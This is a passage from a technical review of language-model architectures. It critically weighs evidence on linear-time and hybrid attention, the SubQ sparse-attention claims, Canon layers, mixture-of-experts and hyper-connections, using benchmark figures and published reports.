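The abstract emphasizes that linear-time models cannot reliably retrieve information from 500 tokens. This is true, but at 8 billion parameters they fall only a few points short at that length. The gap is much larger for the smallest models, one of which scored 72.5%. The results at 2,000 tokens are more damaging, because no linear-time model of any size exceeded 73.3%.

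The standard average can hide a large difference in recall. A GDN2 model beat a Transformer on the 13 benchmarks, 67.9% to 67.1%, but with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text it found the birth year only 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the Transformer. Perplexity was no better a guide, since all the linear-time models at 8 billion parameters had a lower perplexity on WikiText than the plain Transformer. This is further evidence against judging architectures by loss alone, at least when they handle context so differently.

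Some popular recall tests also miss the weakness. In one, the model must find a sentence stating that a "special magic number" for some word is, for example, 7392041. Every model in the study scored at least 99.4% when the text was 500 tokens long. Two linear-time models trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens scored 100% on one version of the test with 8,000 tokens. The odd sentence stands out from the surrounding text, which makes it easier to store than an ordinary detail such as a birth year.

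A full memory probably does not explain the failures in this test, because five names and years take up very little of a memory with a million numbers per layer. But the question comes last, so the model must learn in advance to keep those facts while hundreds of other tokens pass through its memory. A Transformer keeps every token, so it does not need to learn this. Allen-Zhu therefore suspects a problem of learning and does not rule out that much longer training or better data would solve it. The linear-time models did improve with size.

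The main weakness of this evidence is that Allen-Zhu designed both the models and the birth-year task. He has published the program that generates the questions but not the trained linear-time models, so checking their scores would require training them again. Still, two sets of tests by other researchers support the same conclusion. On questions about a supplied passage, the plain 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 64.7% and the best linear-time model 62.1%. An earlier study that Allen-Zhu cites found that an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens struggled to look up entries in a phone book.

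With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the plain 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer found the year only 39.8% of the time. At 5,000 tokens, beyond the length used in training, plain Transformers of every size scored below 3%, and the best linear-time models beat them.

### What a sum over four tokens can replace

Allen-Zhu had also proposed an addition called Canon layers, in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. A Canon layer mixes each token's vector h_t with those of the three tokens before it,

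h′_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t−3},

where the four w are learned vectors of weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A name shows why this helps. If "Ann Lee" occurs early in a text and "Ann" occurs again later, the model should predict "Lee". The first "Ann" cannot look ahead to see what follows it, so one layer has to copy information about "Ann" to the position of "Lee", and a later layer can then match the second "Ann" to that position. A Canon layer does the copying directly, and attention is free for other work.

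Short filters of this kind are older than Canon. Mamba2, GLA and Gated DeltaNet already contain one. When Allen-Zhu removed Mamba2's filter in Part 4.1, its performance dropped to that of GLA, the simpler design. This suggests that much of Mamba2's advantage came from the filter rather than the elaborate memory update.

In Part 4.2 he added Canon at three more points in each layer of the linear-time models and at four points in the Transformer. The table gives the average over the 13 standard benchmarks without and with Canon.

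| Design | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |

Without Canon, GDN2 scored higher than GLA5 at every size. With Canon, their scores were within 0.3 points and their training losses were almost the same. Allen-Zhu concludes that the delta rule and Mamba2's update may do little more than mix neighboring tokens, which Canon does while adding less than 0.2% to the parameter count.

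The evidence for this is good at the smaller sizes but weaker at 8 billion parameters, where GDN2 led by only 0.4 points without Canon and still led by a point with it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At that size, the matching loss curves are more convincing than the scores, because both models saw the same data in the same order. The conclusion about Mamba2 applies only to Allen-Zhu's version, which has half as many memory layers as the original and adds feed-forward parts. The delta rule didn't clearly help with recall either. With Canon and 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, GDN2 found the birth year 47.9%, 54.9% and 68.2% of the time at the three sizes, compared with 48.3%, 71.4% and 66.6% for GLA5.

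### Canon's own gain was invisible at first

Canon also improves ordinary Transformers, but researchers working at the usual academic scale could not have detected the improvement. Part 4.1 reports that with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, changing the random seed moved accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while the designs differed by only 1 to 2 points. Allen-Zhu had found Canon's benefits on small artificial tasks, each built to test a single skill.

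The gain became clear with 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In all four combinations of model size and token budget, the worst Transformer with Canon beat the best one without it. At 8 billion parameters, the version with Canon needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of the version without it. Because the original code made each training step about 13% slower, the saving in training time was roughly 20%. Faster code has since cut the slowdown to 2–3% in a benchmark on a different model.

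If the addition did nothing, the Canon version would win all eight matched pairs of runs by luck once in 256 tries. The true probability is higher because the pairs are not fully independent (many share a data order, for example), but chance is still an unlikely explanation. We can be less sure that Canon alone produced the gain, because the Transformers with Canon also encode token positions differently, and the large runs did not separate the two changes. We also don't know that the number of tokens made the gain visible, since Allen-Zhu switched to better data as well.

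Allen-Zhu was testing his own proposal in this part of the study, so it is not an independent check. Adoption by others is better evidence. He reports that two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, now include short filters, partly in positions similar to Canon's. Neither uses his full design, so this supports the general idea of mixing neighboring tokens more than his particular version of it.

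### Converting a finished Transformer

Training a linear-time model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have instead replaced the attention in trained Transformers with linear attention, then trained the models further. One such method, LoLCATs, needs only 40 million tokens for this further training. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared such conversions with sliding-window attention, a much simpler way of saving memory.

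Their alternative is a sliding window in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens and the first four in the text. Performance collapses when the window excludes those four, because Transformers learn to direct unneeded attention to them. Most papers on linear attention had compared their methods with windows that left out the first four tokens, which is another case of a weak baseline.

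On six standard tests, a 64-token window retained 99.0% of the original models' average score without any training, compared with 99.1% for the best conversion method. One of the window's wins looks doubtful because its scores for QwQ-32B are identical to the original's on all six tests, so the window may not have been active in that run. Even without that model, the result shows that these tests hardly require anything more than 64 tokens back, so a linear-time model can do well on them without good recall.

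Both approaches did worse on harder tasks. A model that solved 75.6% of a set of school mathematics problems solved none with a 64-token window, 41.7% with a 512-token window, and 29.6% after the better of two conversions to linear attention. When Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues hid a piece of information in 4,000 tokens, a model with a 128-token window found it 12.6% of the time in one version of the test, and LoLCATs never did. These results are a strong argument against conversions that use little compute, but they do not apply to linear-time models trained from scratch, which can learn to use their memory from the start of training.

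### Two opposite reports on one day

A hybrid uses full attention in some layers and linear-time layers for the rest. The Chinese company MiniMax built one, MiniMax-Text-01, from Lightning Attention and full attention, but returned to full attention in every layer for its next main series, M2. Many developers asked why, and Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, answered in a blog post. MiniMax (2025) published a version on October 30.

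Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on the leading benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, it showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require combining several pieces of information. The team then developed substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. Sun wrote that they had not yet run experiments to check whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model.

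Sun gives no figures for the deficits, so outsiders cannot judge their size. Allen-Zhu's results make it plausible that smaller experiments would have missed them, because nearly every model failed his test, which therefore could not show which design was better. He gave his models three birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage vanished once he added 500 tokens of other text.

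MiniMax did publish figures for another kind of hybrid, which mixes full attention with sliding-window attention. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), this hybrid scored 85.6% on MMLU, against 85.5% for full attention. On a test of finding common words in 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 72%, against 90% for full attention. After further training for use as an agent, the hybrid did worse than full attention on a test of fixing software (50.2% to 54.7%) but better on a simulated retail service (67.5% to 62.3%). The comparison may be unfair to the hybrid, because MiniMax converted it from a model already trained with full attention. Sun explains that patterns for looking things up form early in training and hardly change later.

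Practical problems also mattered. A linear-time memory was more sensitive to rounding than a KV cache, and it made it harder to use prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that these are limits of current software, not of the designs.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result on the same day that MiniMax's explanation appeared on Hugging Face. Its hybrid model had 48 billion parameters and used 3 billion of them for each token. With an identical training recipe, the hybrid outperformed a version with full attention in every layer "with a sizeable margin across all evaluated tasks", including tasks with long texts. It also reduced the KV cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

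Both reports may be right, because they tested different kinds of linear attention. MiniMax used Lightning Attention, whose memory fades at a fixed rate. Zhang and colleagues used Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what to forget, but this was their own design, and the shared recipe may have suited it better. MiniMax had already dropped its hybrid design in the M2 series, so it had less reason to favor either answer, but it published no measurements of the linear version. Settling the disagreement would require a third party to run a matched comparison at large scale, with tests of multi-step reasoning over long texts.

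### Three linear layers to one of attention

In September 2025, before such a comparison was available, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which interleaves Gated DeltaNet with full attention (vLLM, 2025). Marie (2026) notes in *Qwen3.5* that this 80-billion-parameter model did worse than an older one with 32 billion parameters. The architecture may not have been the cause, however, because Qwen3-Next was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the older generation on 36 trillion.

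In February 2026 Alibaba used the same approach in Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model in its main series. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* reports roughly three linear layers for each layer of full attention. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka's (2026) survey of that month's releases, shows that developers still disagreed. Ant Group released a trillion-parameter hybrid that used Lightning Attention, the method MiniMax had abandoned, while MiniMax's own M2.5 kept full attention throughout. Raschka says Qwen's hybrids keep some full attention layers because Gated DeltaNet retrieves information less precisely, which fits Allen-Zhu's measurements.

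The ratio of linear to full-attention layers determines how much a hybrid can save. If three layers in four need no KV cache, the cache shrinks by 75%, the figure reported for Kimi Linear. But the remaining layers still compare every token with every earlier one, so the computation for a very long text still grows with the square of its length. Hybrids therefore save a large constant factor without achieving the original goal of computation that grows only in proportion to length.

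The largest hybrid so far is K3, which Kimi (2026) announced in July, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Arxiviq's summary of *Kimi K3* says that this model too has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. Kimi also addressed one of MiniMax's practical objections by contributing code for prefix caching to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. K3 shows that a hybrid can work at very large scale, but not how much the linear layers contributed, because the claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 comes from many changes made together.

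The attention layers that remain in hybrids are also changing. SemiAnalysis describes a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as having 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 layers of sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected parts of the earlier text. MiniMax also moved to sparse attention in its M3 model. Sparse attention avoids most comparisons between tokens but, unlike a fixed-size memory, keeps individual tokens available for lookup.

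## SubQ: a commercial claim with the design kept private

On May 5, 2026, a Miami startup called Subquadratic announced SubQ, a language model that uses sparse attention. Justin Dangel, then the chief executive, wrote in *Introducing SubQ* (2026) that the model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than quadratically as in standard attention, without the usual loss of accuracy. He also reported a research result with 12 million tokens, a length at which he said SubQ needed almost 1,000 times less attention compute than other leading models. The company offered a version called SubQ 1M-Preview in a private beta.

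Subquadratic disclosed the general idea, some speed measurements and scores on a few benchmarks. Its *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) explains that Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA) selects which positions to attend to by their content, then computes exact attention over them. The company withheld its selection method and the trained parameters, so outsiders could neither rebuild nor inspect the model. News coverage such as *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model* reported that researchers were demanding independent proof. Cuth (2026), in *Real company. Unverified claims*, confirmed that the company and its $29 million in funding were real, but found that nobody had independently reproduced the main figures.

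The comparisons with rivals were also selective. On each of two tests, Dangel cited a version of Claude that SubQ beat and left out one that beat SubQ. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, he compared SubQ's 81.8% with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the company's fuller tables also list 87.6% for Opus 4.7. On MRCR v2, a test of finding several similar items scattered through a long text, he compared the production model's 65.9% with 32.2% for Opus 4.7, but the fuller tables also list 78.3% for Opus 4.6.

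### The cost of choosing what to read

Sparse attention that selects by content has two steps. First, a selector, often called an indexer, scores earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one. Then ordinary attention runs over only the k highest-scoring tokens. Raschka explains that k is 2,048 in DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

For a text of n tokens, the reading step costs about n · k, which grows in proportion to the text. But a selector that scores every earlier token makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, as many as full attention does. Each comparison is cheap, because the selector uses fewer heads and lower precision. If scoring a token costs a fraction r of what reading it costs, then

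selection cost / reading cost ≈ r · n / (2k),

and this ratio grows with the length of the text. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, calculate that in DeepSeek's design the two costs are equal at about 52,000 tokens. At 1 million tokens selection costs 16 times as much as reading, and at 12 million it costs 190 times as much.

*Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result for another model, GLM-5.3-Flash. When one of its sparse attention layers processed 10 million tokens, selection took 98% of the time. The model merges every four keys into one before scoring them, which reduces the computation by a constant factor, but the computation still grows quadratically with the number of tokens.

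Subquadratic's central claim is that its selector is linear too, so that the work per token stays the same however long the text is. A selector could achieve this by, for example, sorting keys into many small buckets and having each query look only in its own bucket, though it might miss relevant keys in other buckets. However, no such shortcut can work on every text. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) points out that retrieving arbitrary tokens from random text would require full quadratic attention.

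Ordinary language is easier, but Lufkin and colleagues found that in six fiction books, the number of tokens needed to capture a given share of a model's attention still grew with the length of the text, though more slowly than the text itself. A selector limited to a fixed number of tokens would therefore capture a smaller share of attention as texts got longer, unless training reduced the number of tokens the model needed.

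### What Appen measured

Subquadratic asked Appen, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, to test SubQ. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) compared SSA with FlashAttention-2, a widely used program that computes full attention efficiently. With 1 million tokens on an Nvidia B200 chip, SSA took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long. An earlier version of the brief reports that when the text grew eightfold, from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, SSA took 7.95 times as long and FlashAttention-2 took 66.55 times as long.

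This is good evidence that SSA's cost is close to linear up to 1 million tokens, but weaker evidence that it stays so at 12 million. Suppose that 3% of SSA's time at 1 million tokens came from a quadratic part. Its total time would then have grown 8.2-fold, instead of the 8-fold expected from a purely linear cost. The company's table of timings shows 8.2-fold growth and Appen's shows 7.95-fold, so these measurements cannot rule out a quadratic part of that size. At 12 million tokens, the quadratic part would take 144 times as long as at 1 million and make up about 27% of the total time.

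Appen also tested retrieval with RULER, a set of 13 tasks that involve finding, counting and connecting items in long texts. At 128,000 tokens SubQ averaged 95.6%, against the 94.8% that Dangel had reported for Opus 4.6. With 100 questions per task, the standard error of SubQ's average is about half a point, so the lead could easily be chance. SubQ found a single planted fact every time but scored only 83% and 68% on the two hardest tasks with several competing facts.

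In this commissioned evaluation, Appen's staff sent benchmark questions to Subquadratic's servers and scored the answers, which can confirm a score but not which design produced it. According to the later version of the brief, Appen also received the key algorithm code for the speed test, reviewed it and ran both methods side by side. That makes the timings more credible, but Appen did not publish how the selector works. To replicate the results, another team would have to build SSA from a description and train a model with it, and no such description exists.

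Payment can affect which tests are run and how generously the results are interpreted, though it does not make Appen's numbers wrong. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh wrote that the SWE-Bench score signaled no loss of quality from sparse attention. To show that, they would have needed to test a full-attention version of the same model with the same training, which they did not do. A month later, *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) described SWE-Bench as easier to game than LiveCodeBench, the coding test the paper used for Subquadratic's next model.

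### The June report

That model was SubQ 1.1 Small. Ramirez and colleagues published a technical report on it in June but called the mechanism of SSA "outside the scope". They did disclose that they started with an open-weight model, which they did not name, and replaced its full attention with SSA. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) adds that the company then trained it on roughly a trillion more tokens of books, documents and code. Dangel had called the architecture "a ground-up redesign of how attention works". That may be true of the attention, but SubQ 1.1 Small's knowledge and coding ability came partly from the original open-weight model.

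The conversion also makes it hard to say what SSA contributed. Ramirez and colleagues found that further training on long texts was the most consistent predictor of better retrieval. They acknowledge running no controlled ablations that gave different architectures the same training, so a model with another kind of attention might have improved just as much.

SubQ 1.1 Small scored 99.12% on RULER at 128,000 tokens. This is an average over 13 tasks, so the errors on all of them total about 11.4 percentage points, and the score on the hardest task must have risen from 68% in May to at least 88%. The company says Appen verified its benchmark results, but Appen's public summary does not include this one.

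The later results, however, did not include MRCR. In May the company had presented SubQ's 86.2% on that test as the clearest evidence that the model could really use a long text. In June, Ramirez and colleagues wrote that versions of the model that did better on MRCR were sometimes worse at the practical tasks they cared about, such as reasoning about a large codebase. This is a useful warning about the benchmark and a reason to give less weight to the May score.

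Press coverage became more favorable after Appen's tests. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reported that independent benchmarks supported much of the claim. It also quoted Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought the company might have built something useful but said "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" that it had solved the attention bottleneck.

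### One planted fact in 12 million tokens

The evidence for the 12-million-token claim is a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which testers plant one distinctive fact in a long unrelated text and ask the model to return it exactly. Ramirez and colleagues report 100% accuracy at 1 and 2 million tokens and 98% at 6 and 12 million, although most of the long-text training was at 1 million. They credit all these results to SubQ 1.1 Small, but according to Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, a "nano" variant produced the results at 6 and 12 million.

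Each result rests on 50 questions. For 49 correct answers out of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 89% to almost 100%.

At 12 million tokens the model attended to only 0.13% of token pairs, so it could not have found the facts by luck. The test shows that the selector can locate a distinctive item almost anywhere in a text of that length. But the model is told what to look for, and the planted fact resembles nothing around it. A lawyer checking a contract may instead have to choose between similar clauses, or notice an exception without knowing it exists. Allen-Zhu's birth-year experiments showed that models can pass planted-fact tests and still lose ordinary details.

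Harder tests at these lengths give much lower scores, even when a model attends to all the text. Kubicek and colleagues ran Qwen-3.8-27B, which uses full attention, far beyond its advertised context length. At 10 million tokens, it scored 59.9% on RULER. It scored 19.8% on PaperTrail, a test they built by planting linked facts in a large collection of scientific papers. The model has no selector, so selection errors can't explain these scores. A high needle score at 12 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason over that much text.

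### Two methods that others can test

In October 2026, two teams published detailed descriptions of selectors meant to avoid quadratic scaling. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, had already presented another sparse method, with public code, in July.

Lufkin and colleagues at Zyphra built a selector that summarizes each small chunk of text with a few vectors, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and so on up a tree. For each query, the selector starts at the top. At each level it keeps the smallest set of branches that holds a chosen share of the estimated attention, such as 95%, and looks only inside those. The team added the selector to an existing 35-billion-parameter model by training on 1 billion tokens, without changing the model's own parameters. A version with six levels scored 93.3% on RULER, against 96.0% with full attention,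 while reading 1% to 6% of the stored tokens. The RULER texts ran to about 256,000 tokens. The large speed-ups the team predicts beyond 1 million tokens come from a performance model, not from timed runs.

Kubicek and colleagues, at Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich, group keys by similarity instead of position and compare each query with the average of each group. They released their code and tested the method on up to 10 million tokens. In the simpler version, each query still checks every group, so computation grows quadratically with the number of tokens, n, though with a smaller constant. A second version arranges the groups in a tree, which reduces the computation for selection to n · log n.

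On GLM-5.3-Flash at 10 million tokens, the simpler version scored 66.8% on RULER and the tree version 55.8%. At that length the tree version was already faster at generating new tokens but still slower at processing the input, so the best practical choice for reading a long text was still quadratic. Avoiding quadratic scaling lowered accuracy by 11 points. This makes it more surprising that Subquadratic's selector, which is supposed to need even less computation, would lose no accuracy. However, Kubicek and colleagues left the rest of the model unchanged, and they consider it an open question whether training the whole model with sparse attention would close the gap, so their result doesn't refute Subquadratic's claim.

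The same experiment shows how much smaller a speed-up can be for a whole model than for one layer. In a single layer, the simpler version processed text 22.7 times as fast as the model's original sparse attention. For the whole model, the wait for the first word of an answer was only 2.2 to 5.8 times shorter, depending on how the work was divided among chips. Subquadratic's 56-fold figure is also for a single attention layer, and it compares that layer with full attention, which is slower than GLM-5.3-Flash's original sparse attention.

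### Savant and the state of the claim in December

On December 2, 2026, Subquadratic opened its Savant model to the public, with a context of 4 million tokens. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, asked why the model did not offer the 12 million that the company had advertised in May. Alex Whedon, now the chief executive, answered that customers first needed time to get used to such large inputs.

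Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens but gives no competitor's score at that length. If outsiders confirm it, this will be a much stronger result than any needle test. The company also reports that Savant takes 10.3 seconds to begin answering with 1 million tokens of input and 45.0 seconds with 4 million. These times cover the whole model and grow nearly linearly, since four times the text takes 4.4 times as long. But at 1 million tokens, the advantage over existing sparse attention may be modest. Kubicek and colleagues measured 13.5 seconds for the unmodified GLM-5.3-Flash on eight B300 chips, although the two models, and probably the hardware, differ.

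No outside tests of Savant seem to have appeared in its first three days. Subquadratic quotes the founder of CRED, a customer, as saying that Savant matched leading models on financial filings at about a twentieth of the cost. The company chose that testimonial, which comes without supporting data.

The May claims of a large speed advantage over full attention at 1 million tokens and accurate retrieval at 128,000 tokens now have fairly good support. The claim of almost 1,000 times less compute has become narrower. Attending to 0.13% of pairs is a reduction of about 770 times, and only relative to full attention, which some leading models no longer use in every layer. Ramirez and colleagues calculate a 191-fold saving over DeepSeek's design at 12 million tokens. Even that assumes selection takes no compute, because the total they list for SSA at every length equals the compute for DeepSeek's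 reading step alone. For Savant, the company reports a 575-fold saving over full attention at 4 million tokens and says it did count selection.

Nobody outside the company has checked whether the computation needed for selection still grows linearly beyond 1 million tokens, or whether Savant is as accurate at 4 million tokens as reported. Users can now investigate both by running RULER through the public interface at several lengths and timing the answers, though timing can miss extra computation if the server assigns more chips to long requests. They would need a published design, or a full-attention version of the same model with the same training, to find out whether SSA itself is responsible for the results.

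## Designs that held up, and designs that small tests misjudged

Other companies cannot adopt Subquadratic's selector because nobody outside the company knows how it works. When a design is public, competitors can try it in their own models and drop it if it performs poorly. Mixture-of-experts has held up well under this kind of testing, and most of the largest open-weight models now use it. Hyper-connections and attention residuals are also used in large models, although both did badly in the 2026 re-test by Zhao and colleagues.

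### How mixture-of-experts works

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward part, so enlarging that part makes every token more expensive. A mixture-of-experts layer instead contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small component called the router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix, which gives each expert a score. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights g_i. The layer's output is

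y = Σ g_i · E_i(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and the sum covers only the chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has 8 experts with 10 million parameters each, and the router picks k = 2 of them for each token. For one token, it picks experts 3 and 5 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, so the output is 0.7 · E_3(x) + 0.3 · E_5(x). The layer has 80 million parameters, but only 20 million are active for this token, and the next token may use a different pair of experts.

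The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report, takes this much further. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 experts to choose from and one shared expert that every token uses. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. The router picks 6 experts per token, which gives

total: 61 × 385 × 66 million ≈ 1.55 trillion
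active: 61 × 7 × 66 million ≈ 28 billion.

The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, including those in attention and the other components, and uses 49 billion of them, or about 3%, for each token.

The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Raschka notes that Qwen3-Coder-Next uses only 3 of its 80 billion parameters per token but still takes 51 GB of memory to run. Training is also harder. If the router sends more tokens to a few experts early on, those experts improve faster and get still more tokens, so developers add rules that spread the tokens across experts. DeepSeek's team traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. The team found two remedies that worked, but says it does not fully understand why.

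### From Google's experiments to the default

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google showed in 2017 that a network could have thousands of experts. Other Google teams then brought the idea to Transformers, most simply in the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert. It did best in Google's 2021 re-test, with five times the baseline's parameters but about the same computation. A baseline with as many parameters would probably have beaten it, but would have needed much more computation. The claim that has held up is therefore that experts improve performance for a given amount of computation.

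The large models for which Raschka's survey of early 2026 lists active parameters use 3% to 6% of their parameters per token. Examples are GLM-5 (40 of 744 billion), Qwen3.5 (17 of 397 billion) and Kimi K2.5 (32 billion of a trillion). Nanbeige 4.1, which at 3 billion parameters is small enough to run locally, keeps an ordinary feed-forward part. This makes sense on a laptop, where memory is often scarcer than computing power.

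Two smaller changes, the gated activation SwiGLU and the simpler RMS normalization, have spread just as widely. Zhao and colleagues describe both as standard in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. DeepSeek's expert networks also use SwiGLU. Each change takes only a few lines of code and hardly changes how much compute training takes, so other teams could easily try it.

### Several paths instead of one

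In a standard Transformer, each attention or feed-forward part F adds its output to a running vector, x ← x + F(x). Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed keeping several such vectors, called streams, usually four. If the rows of a matrix X are the streams, the update becomes

X ← B X + C F(A X).

The weights in A control how much F reads from each stream, the weights in C control how much of F's output goes to each stream, and the matrix B mixes the streams. The network learns all three and can adjust them for every token. F still processes a single vector of the usual width, so the total arithmetic hardly changes.

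The inventors at ByteDance trained their models on 500 billion tokens. With hyper-connections, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters converged 1.8 times as fast and scored 6 points higher on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions. A dense model with 1 billion parameters raised its average score from 62.5% to 63.8% with four streams, but did slightly worse than the baseline with one.

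When DeepSeek tried the design at 27 billion parameters, the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to B. A signal from an early layer is multiplied by one mixing matrix after another, and nothing keeps it close to its original strength. If every layer amplified the signal by 10%, it would be about 3,000 times as strong after 84 layers. The team measured peak amplification of about that size.

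DeepSeek's remedy, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, requires the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. With two streams, for example, the rows of B could be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum of the streams stays the same. Multiplying such matrices preserves both properties. The largest amplification fell from about 3,000 to 1.6. It stayed above 1 because the program enforces the rule only approximately.

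At 27 billion parameters, mHC finished with a loss 0.021 below that of the ordinary design. It averaged 57.6% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary design and 56.7% for unconstrained hyper-connections. Training took 6.7% longer.

### What the 2026 re-test had left out

Zhao and colleagues reported that hyper-connections lowered accuracy by 2 points in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In a model with 3 billion, training broke down at step 18,300 of 44,000. They tried one seed at each size. To explain the conflict with earlier results, they wrote that the inventors had reported gains in a model with 671 billion parameters and that DeepSeek-V3 had used the design.

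Neither statement matches the original reports. The largest language models in the inventors' paper had 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* lists mHC as an upgrade over V3, and the DeepSeek models that use it are V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion). Model size doesn't explain the conflict well either. The inventors found a gain in an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, and in DeepSeek's tests the advantage shrank slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

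A better explanation is that the Tencent team tested a different design. Its version keeps the ordinary path and adds a second stream that holds a slowly changing average of earlier outputs. It has no mixing matrix B or reading weights A, because modifications could not access each part's input in the shared program.

In DeepSeek's own ablation, adding B alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding A and C as well brought the total reduction to 0.027. B seems to account for most of the improvement, but its share depends on the order in which the team added the pieces. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried other combinations in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters.

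| Version | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single path | 1.678 | 52.4% |
| Learned reading and writing, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4% |
| Fixed reading and writing, unconstrained mixing | 1.660 | 56.0% |
| Learned reading and writing, constrained mixing (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0% |
| Fixed reading, learned writing, no mixing | 1.676 | 53.6% |
| Learned reading, fixed writing, no mixing | 1.678 | 52.8% |

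Mixing and the pair of learned weights have largely the same effect. A model needs one or the other, and whichever researchers add first will appear to produce most of the gain. The Tencent version had neither mixing nor learned reading, so from these results we would expect it to provide almost no benefit.

But they do not explain why it did worse than the baseline. The second stream may have done harm, or the shared training recipe may not have suited the design. ByteDance's team had kept most of its baseline's settings but changed the initial scale of some parameters and exempted others from weight decay. A lower learning rate might also have prevented the breakdown at 3 billion parameters. That breakdown does not confirm the instability DeepSeek found, because DeepSeek's came from the mixing matrices that Tencent had omitted.

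A more complete outside test supports the original claim. Zhang, Qin and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and elsewhere compared the designs at 30 billion parameters. mHC averaged 62.9% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary design. The researchers had not invented mHC, though they were promoting their own simplified version.

Their results give less support to DeepSeek's constraint. A version without mixing scored 62.8%, so constrained mixing added nothing measurable. In a stress test at ten times the usual learning rate, mHC's gradients jumped to 1.9 million, while the version without mixing stayed stable.

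*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) seems to point the other way. Switching off the mixing in the first 22 layers of a trained mHC model raised its perplexity by 41%, compared with only 1.9% for the remaining layers. But a trained model depends on whatever it learned to use, so training models without mixing from the start, as Zhang, Qin and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the design needs it.

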